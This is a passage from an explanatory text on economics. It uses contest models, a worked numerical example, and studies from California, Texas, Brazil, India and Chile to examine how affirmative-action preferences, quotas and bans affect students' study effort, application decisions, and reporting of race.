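When voters or judges change how colleges may treat a group of applicants, they move the cutoff that the group faces. A college that adds b points to a group's scores lowers the group's cutoff by b, and banning this raises the cutoff by b, just as a new penalty of b would. The contest models predict that members of the group will then study more or less before they apply, depending on how far they are from the new cutoff.

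California stopped its public universities from using racial preferences, starting with the students who entered in 1998. According to *The effect of banning affirmative action on human capital accumulation* (Antonovics and Backes, 2014), the Berkeley campus admitted 52 percent of applicants from underrepresented minorities (Black, Hispanic and Native American students) in the three years before the ban and 25 percent in the three years after. The rate for everyone else fell from 32 to 28 percent. Suppose the applicants in each group differ only by luck, which follows the normal curve from Lena's example. Then the cutoff rose by 0.72 standard deviations for minority applicants and 0.12 for the others, and for applicants who kept their effort the same, the return to a little more work fell by 20 percent in the first group and 6 percent in the second.

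Reforms like this show how students respond to a known rule, which is close to perceived bias but not the same. Students can read about a ban, while an applicant who suspects biased readers has to guess β. The Los Angeles Times printed more than 900 articles that mentioned Proposition 209, the California ban, between 1996 and 2001. An applicant may also think that scoring after a ban is fair and still find a place out of reach. Others may react to more than their odds. *College Affirmative Action Bans and Health Behavior Among Teens*, a conference abstract, suggests that bans could make teenagers see the contest as unfair and lower their ambitions, while stiffer competition pushes them to try harder. If effort falls after a ban, admissions data alone cannot show whether students are responding to changed odds or to feeling unwelcome.

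### Who should respond, and how

Most students compete for places at a range of colleges rather than to clear a single cutoff. An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of reserving places in such a contest. Students from two equally large groups compete for one place each, and the values of the places are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Effort e lowers a student's payoff by e/θ, where θ is the student's ability. Low abilities are the most common in the disadvantaged group and high abilities in the other, and abilities across both groups combined are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

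A student who works a little harder overtakes the rivals just above her and gets a slightly better college. In equilibrium the abler students work harder, and the effort of a student with ability a is

the sum of θ × f(θ) over all abilities θ below a,

where f(θ) is the density of rivals at ability θ. In an open contest f is 1 everywhere, and effort comes to a²/2. If each group competes separately for its own representative set of places, f for the disadvantaged group is 2(1 − θ), and effort comes to a² − 2a³/3.

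| Ability | Share of the disadvantaged group above it | Effort, open contest | Effort, reserved places | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 0.031 | 0.052 | +67% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.125 | 0.167 | +33% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 0.281 | 0.281 | none |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.405 | 0.324 | −20% |

Reserving places raises effort for 94 percent of the disadvantaged group, because a little more work would now put them ahead of many rivals near their own level. The top 6 percent lose their closest rivals, who were mostly in the other group, and can work less. Average effort in the disadvantaged group rises by a fifth. In the other group, the most able 44 percent work harder and the rest work less, and average effort rises by 7 percent. A ban on reserved places would reverse every change shown in the table.

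### A mathematics contest with reserved prizes

Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022), in *Affirmative action and human capital investment*, tested this prediction with pupils in the fifth to eighth grades. The pupils competed for cash prizes, which varied in size with their rank in a mathematics exam, and could prepare on a website that recorded their study. Each contest put two adjacent grades together, so the younger pupils were at a disadvantage because they had studied a year less of mathematics. The researchers randomly assigned pupils either to an open contest or to one with a quota, which reserved a proportional share of the prizes for the lower grade.

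The quota increased study and improved exam results for most of the younger pupils and for the younger group on average, but results fell among the most able of them. Both findings match the table. Pupils were assigned to the rules at random, so the groups should not have differed systematically beforehand. The website recorded study directly, so the evidence for the gains does not rest on exam scores alone.

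The experiment provides less evidence about β, because the younger pupils actually knew less mathematics and nobody marked their answers down. The pupils also knew the prize rules, so the experiment cannot show what they would have done if they had only suspected how prizes would be awarded. Preparing for one exam is also a much smaller commitment than years of schoolwork.

### California after the ban

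Antonovics and Backes used records of students who took the SAT, the main American college entrance test, and were due to finish high school between 1994 and 2001. Their data covered all test-takers in California, all Black and Hispanic test-takers nationwide and a quarter of the rest. They first compared the change in California with the change in other states, then tested whether the gaps between racial groups had changed more in California than elsewhere. The table gives their main estimates in standard deviations.

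| Change after the ban, compared with other states | SAT mathematics | SAT verbal | High school GPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| White students | +0.003 | +0.020 | +0.019 |
| Black students, relative to white | +0.022 | +0.011 | +0.069 |
| Hispanic students, relative to white | −0.026 | −0.029 | +0.062 |

These changes are tiny. For example, Hispanic students' relative mathematics scores fell by about 3.5 points, or 4 percent of the gap between Hispanic and white Californians. Antonovics and Backes concluded that there was little evidence of lower achievement or wider racial gaps.

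The estimates are also very imprecise, despite a sample of about 2.5 million students, because only one state changed its rule. To see how much scores vary for other reasons, Antonovics and Backes repeated the calculation as if each of the other states had passed a ban. The resulting interval for Black students' relative mathematics scores ran from −0.29 to +0.22 standard deviations. A true fall of 0.2 standard deviations, about 22 points, would have been indistinguishable from this variation, though it would have widened the 109-point gap between Black and white Californians by a fifth. Antonovics and Backes say they could not have detected even a large change. The study is therefore good evidence that effort did not collapse, but it does little to rule out a moderate fall.

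The ban may also have changed who took the test. Relative to white students, Black students in California became two percentage points less likely to take it, which removed about 4 percent of Black test-takers. If these were mostly weak students, their absence would hide a fall in scores. To check this, Antonovics and Backes replaced them by copying the records of the lowest-scoring 1 percent of Black test-takers four times. Black students' relative scores then fell by 0.05 in mathematics and 0.07 in the verbal section, while their relative grades still rose by 0.06.

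After this correction, both minority groups had slightly lower test scores and slightly better grades. The University of California's selective campuses had meanwhile begun to give less weight to the SAT and more to high school grades and family background, so students may have shifted effort from the test to their grades. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because all the changes in test scores and grades are well within the range that occurred in states without a ban.

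Two earlier studies had found that the ban widened the racial gap in test scores. Furstenberg's study counted students who took the SAT in 1995 and 1996 as unaffected, although the university's regents had voted in July 1995 to end preferences. Caldwell's study drew one of its strongest results from 62 Black Californians, only 17 of whom took the test after the ban. Neither study accounted for the fact that only one state had changed its policy.

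### Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi after 2003

A federal appeals court ended racial preferences in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi in 1996, and a Supreme Court ruling in 2003 allowed them again. Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2024) studied the 2003 change in *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital*. Using nationwide SAT scores, they found that the return of preferences raised the scores of both minority and white students. In Texas school records, the racial gaps in grades, attendance and college applications narrowed.

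The gains among minority students came mainly from the top half of the test-score distribution, where the policy did most to raise the return to studying. The contest models would predict this, since a student far below every selective college's cutoff has little to gain under either rule. The rise among white students also fits the models, in which strong candidates from the group not given preference work harder when preferences bring more rivals close to them. The attendance result is useful because it reflects pupils turning up more often, which a teacher's marking cannot produce.

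The comparison between states has a weakness similar to California's. Antonovics and Backes note that Louisiana and Mississippi were under desegregation orders, so their universities may never have had to obey the 1996 ruling. If so, the 2003 ruling changed little there, and most of the evidence comes from Texas. *Affirmative Action and Pre-College Human Capital*, the study's online appendix, charts SAT scores in the three states from 1998 to 2010 with margins of error clustered by state. Antonovics and Backes warn that such margins can be far too narrow when only a few states change their policy. The Texas school records partly avoid this problem because researchers can compare Texas students for whom the ruling mattered more with those for whom it mattered less.

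### Estimates of who gains and who loses incentive

Some economists model admissions as a contest between students. They estimate how burdensome students find studying by matching the scores the model predicts under the actual rules to the scores in the data. They then calculate what the same students would do under other rules. These *structural* estimates can cover policies that no state has tried, but their accuracy depends on the model's assumptions.

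Hickman (2009), in *Effort, Race Gaps and Affirmative Action*, used American data from 1996, when minority students made up 17.7 percent of new college students but 11 percent of those at the top quarter of colleges, ranked by quality. Hickman estimated that without preferences, minority enrollment at these colleges would fall by a third. This would free between 3 and 4 of every 100 places, adding only about 4 percent to the places of everyone else.

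Preferences narrowed the gap between the median SAT scores of minority and other students by 14 percent, but the average minority score hardly changed. The preferences led minority students in the middle of the range to work harder and those at the top and bottom to work less. The table above shows why effort fell at the top. At the bottom, a likely reason is that the extra points alone put a student ahead of the weakest applicants from the other group, so she needs less effort.

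Hickman compared the American system with race-blind admissions and with a quota. Race-blind admissions produced higher achievement overall than the American system but wider gaps in scores and enrollment. In Hickman's estimates, the quota produced the highest achievement and the narrowest gaps of the three. It closes the enrollment gap by design, as demographic parity does in a contest with one cutoff.

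Quotas are illegal in the United States, but *College Assignment as a Large Contest*, by Bodoh-Creed and Hickman, proves that admission preferences can lead to the same outcomes as quotas, including the same effort from each student. The outcomes depend on how many extra points the college gives at each score. In 2009, Hickman proposed a schedule of extra points, based only on race and grades, that has the same result as a quota and shrinks automatically as the groups become more alike.

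Bodoh-Creed and Hickman later estimated a fuller model that includes graduation and household income after college. They predict that a nationwide ban would move many minority students from the best colleges to the weakest, and lower their incomes and graduation rates. A ban could raise or lower how much a student studies before college, depending on the student's group and cost of learning. They also estimate that competition with other applicants motivates study more than the direct benefit of learning does, except among the top 4 percent of achievers. If that is right, admissions rules strongly influence how much most students study, and it would be surprising to find no response at all.

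### Reserved places in Brazil and India

Brazilian and Indian universities have used explicit quotas, which American law forbids. The University of Brasília reserved places for Black applicants from 2004. *Quotas for scholarship recipients* (2025), a paper on French quotas, cites Francis and Tannuri-Pianto (2012) as finding that the quota did not reduce minority students' preparation. This contradicts the prediction that a lower cutoff makes a group complacent, but it does not support the prediction that a place within reach makes people try harder, unless the two effects cancelled out.

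*Does Affirmative Action Incentivize Schooling?* (Khanna, 2020) found that reserving college places and government jobs in India led the average student from the eligible groups to stay in school about 0.8 years longer. The outcome differs from the one in Brasília. Most of these places and jobs are open only to students who finish school, so many students with little chance of entering a top college could still gain by finishing. The Brazilian students were already preparing for a selective university.

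Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium, in which a preference removes the reason to become qualified, has not appeared in either country. A university that ranks applicants within the reserved group still rewards a higher score, because those applicants compete with each other for places.

### Why the estimates disagree

The reforms in California and Texas differed in more than whether they removed or restored preferences. California's universities replaced open preferences with hidden ones by changing how they weighed tests, grades and family background to admit more minority students. They also raised spending on outreach to schools from about $60 million in 1995 to $180 million in 1999. The estimate for California combines the loss of open preferences with these changes, and the outreach may have raised effort. In Texas, the 2003 ruling restored preferences alongside an existing guarantee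 of admission for the best students in each high school.

An average can also hide a response by a small group. Only one in six California high school graduates applies to the University of California. If the ban lowered these applicants' scores by 0.12 standard deviations and changed nobody else's, the average would fall by 0.02, too little for Antonovics and Backes to detect. They also looked at the quarter of students most likely to apply to Berkeley or Los Angeles and again found small changes, but with even wider margins of error. Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria (2025) estimate that ending racial preferences would have little effect on the share of minority students at less selective colleges, which enroll more than three quarters of American students. Most teenagers therefore face almost the same cutoff with or without a ban.

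Where the cutoff moves, some students try harder and others try less hard. Hickman's average of about zero combines gains in the middle with losses at both ends. Cotton and colleagues separated the decline among the ablest pupils from the gains of the rest, while Akhtari and colleagues found that the gains were in the top half. These last two findings can both be true because, in the numerical example, only the top 6 percent of the disadvantaged group reduce their effort, so the top half as a whole can still gain a great deal.

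Antonovics and Backes expect the ban's long-run effect to be larger than the one they measured, since skills build up over many years. The first Californians to apply under the ban had spent most of their school years under the old rules, and even the last cohort in the study finished school only three years later. The Texas data cover a longer period after the change.

### Where students apply

Applying takes little time and effort compared with studying. Suppose an applicant values a place at 50 times the fees and time an application takes. She should apply whenever her chance of admission is above 2 percent, so a fall from 52 to 25 percent, as at Berkeley, gives her no reason not to apply. But the same fall could easily change how much she studies.

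Card and Krueger (2005), in *Would the Elimination of Affirmative Action Affect Highly Qualified Minority Applicants?*, examined whether students in California and Texas sent their SAT scores to the states' selective public universities, a sign that they meant to apply. Highly qualified Black and Hispanic students sent their scores as often after the bans on affirmative action as before. Bleemer (2022), in *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, found by contrast that California's ban deterred thousands of qualified minority students from applying to any University of California campus.

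The two studies covered different students. Card and Krueger's group had strong records and would probably have been admitted somewhere under either rule. Many of the students Bleemer counted had weaker records, though good enough to be eligible, and their chances fell furthest. Their odds may have dropped so low that applying was pointless. They may also have thought their odds had fallen more than they had, or that the university no longer wanted them. Here the response to a known rule is closest to a response to perceived bias, because a student who never applies does not find out whether she was right.

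Some students dropped out of the admissions process before taking an entrance test. Dickson (2006) found that after the 1996 ruling in Texas, the share of minority high school graduates who took one fell by roughly 3 to 4 percent. *Quotas for scholarship recipients* describes this effect as small, which is true for the number of applicants, but it is large enough to distort a comparison of average test scores. Antonovics and Backes therefore cited it as a warning about their own data.

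### Choosing a high school to rank higher in

From 1998, Texas guaranteed admission to any of its public universities to students who graduated in the top tenth of their high school class. The rule ignores race, but it was meant to keep minority students in the universities after racial preferences ended, since many Texas high schools have mostly Black or Hispanic students. It also made students compete with their classmates instead of with applicants across the state, and families can choose the school.

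Suppose a student would rank 15th in a class of 100 at a selective school and 6th of 100 at her neighborhood school. Only the neighborhood school would guarantee her a place at the University of Texas at Austin, under the rule admitting the top tenth of each class. She could earn the guarantee at the selective school by overtaking five strong classmates, but changing schools may be easier. Cullen, Long and Reback (2013) found in *Jockeying for Position* that students with a reason and an opportunity to choose strategically tended to attend the neighborhood high school instead of a more competitive one. Their arrival usually pushed minority students out of the top tenth, which worked against the purpose of the rule.

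A student who moves to a school with weaker classmates and rises from 15th to 6th in her class has a better record, but she may have studied no harder and may learn less there. A test of the contest models that looked only at effort would miss or misread this response. The same incentive exists in Chile, which since 2013 has added points to the admission scores of students who do better than their schoolmates. Fuentes-Acosta (2025) examines this rule in *Who Wins with Class-Rank College Admissions?*.

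### Whether applicants state their race

A preference also gives applicants a reason to claim to belong to the favoured group. Francis and Tannuri-Pianto found that the quota in Brasília led some applicants to misrepresent their race, while others, especially those with the darkest skin, came to think of themselves as Black. The second group were not necessarily lying, since many people in Brazil could describe their race in more than one way. An increase in applicants who identify as Black after a reform therefore may not mean that more Black people applied.

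In June 2023 the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions nationwide in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favors race-blind admissions, points out that colleges may still consider what applicants choose to write about race in their essays. The Common Application, which most selective colleges accept, lets a college hide the answer to the question about race from its admissions staff. Where a college does so, ticking the box can neither help nor hurt. An applicant who expects a preference or a penalty has to decide instead whether to use some of her essay space to mention her race.

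The share of new students who did not state their race then rose from 4 percent in 2023 to 8 percent in 2024 at Harvard and from 1.8 to 7.7 percent at Princeton, according to the universities. These figures cover only students who enrolled, so they combine changes in who applied, whom the universities chose and who was willing to answer. They do not show which groups stopped answering. Some students may have feared bias, some may have thought the question no longer mattered, and others may have objected to it.

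The missing answers make it harder to measure the effect of the ruling. Suppose a university enrolls 1,000 students in each of two years, and 100 of them belong to a minority both times. In the first year 40 students leave the question blank, 4 of them from the minority, and the university reports a minority share of 96 in 960, or 10 percent. In the second year 80 leave it blank. The reported share falls to 6.1 percent if the additional 40 all belong to the minority and rises to 10.4 percent if none of them do, although the actual share is still 10 percent.
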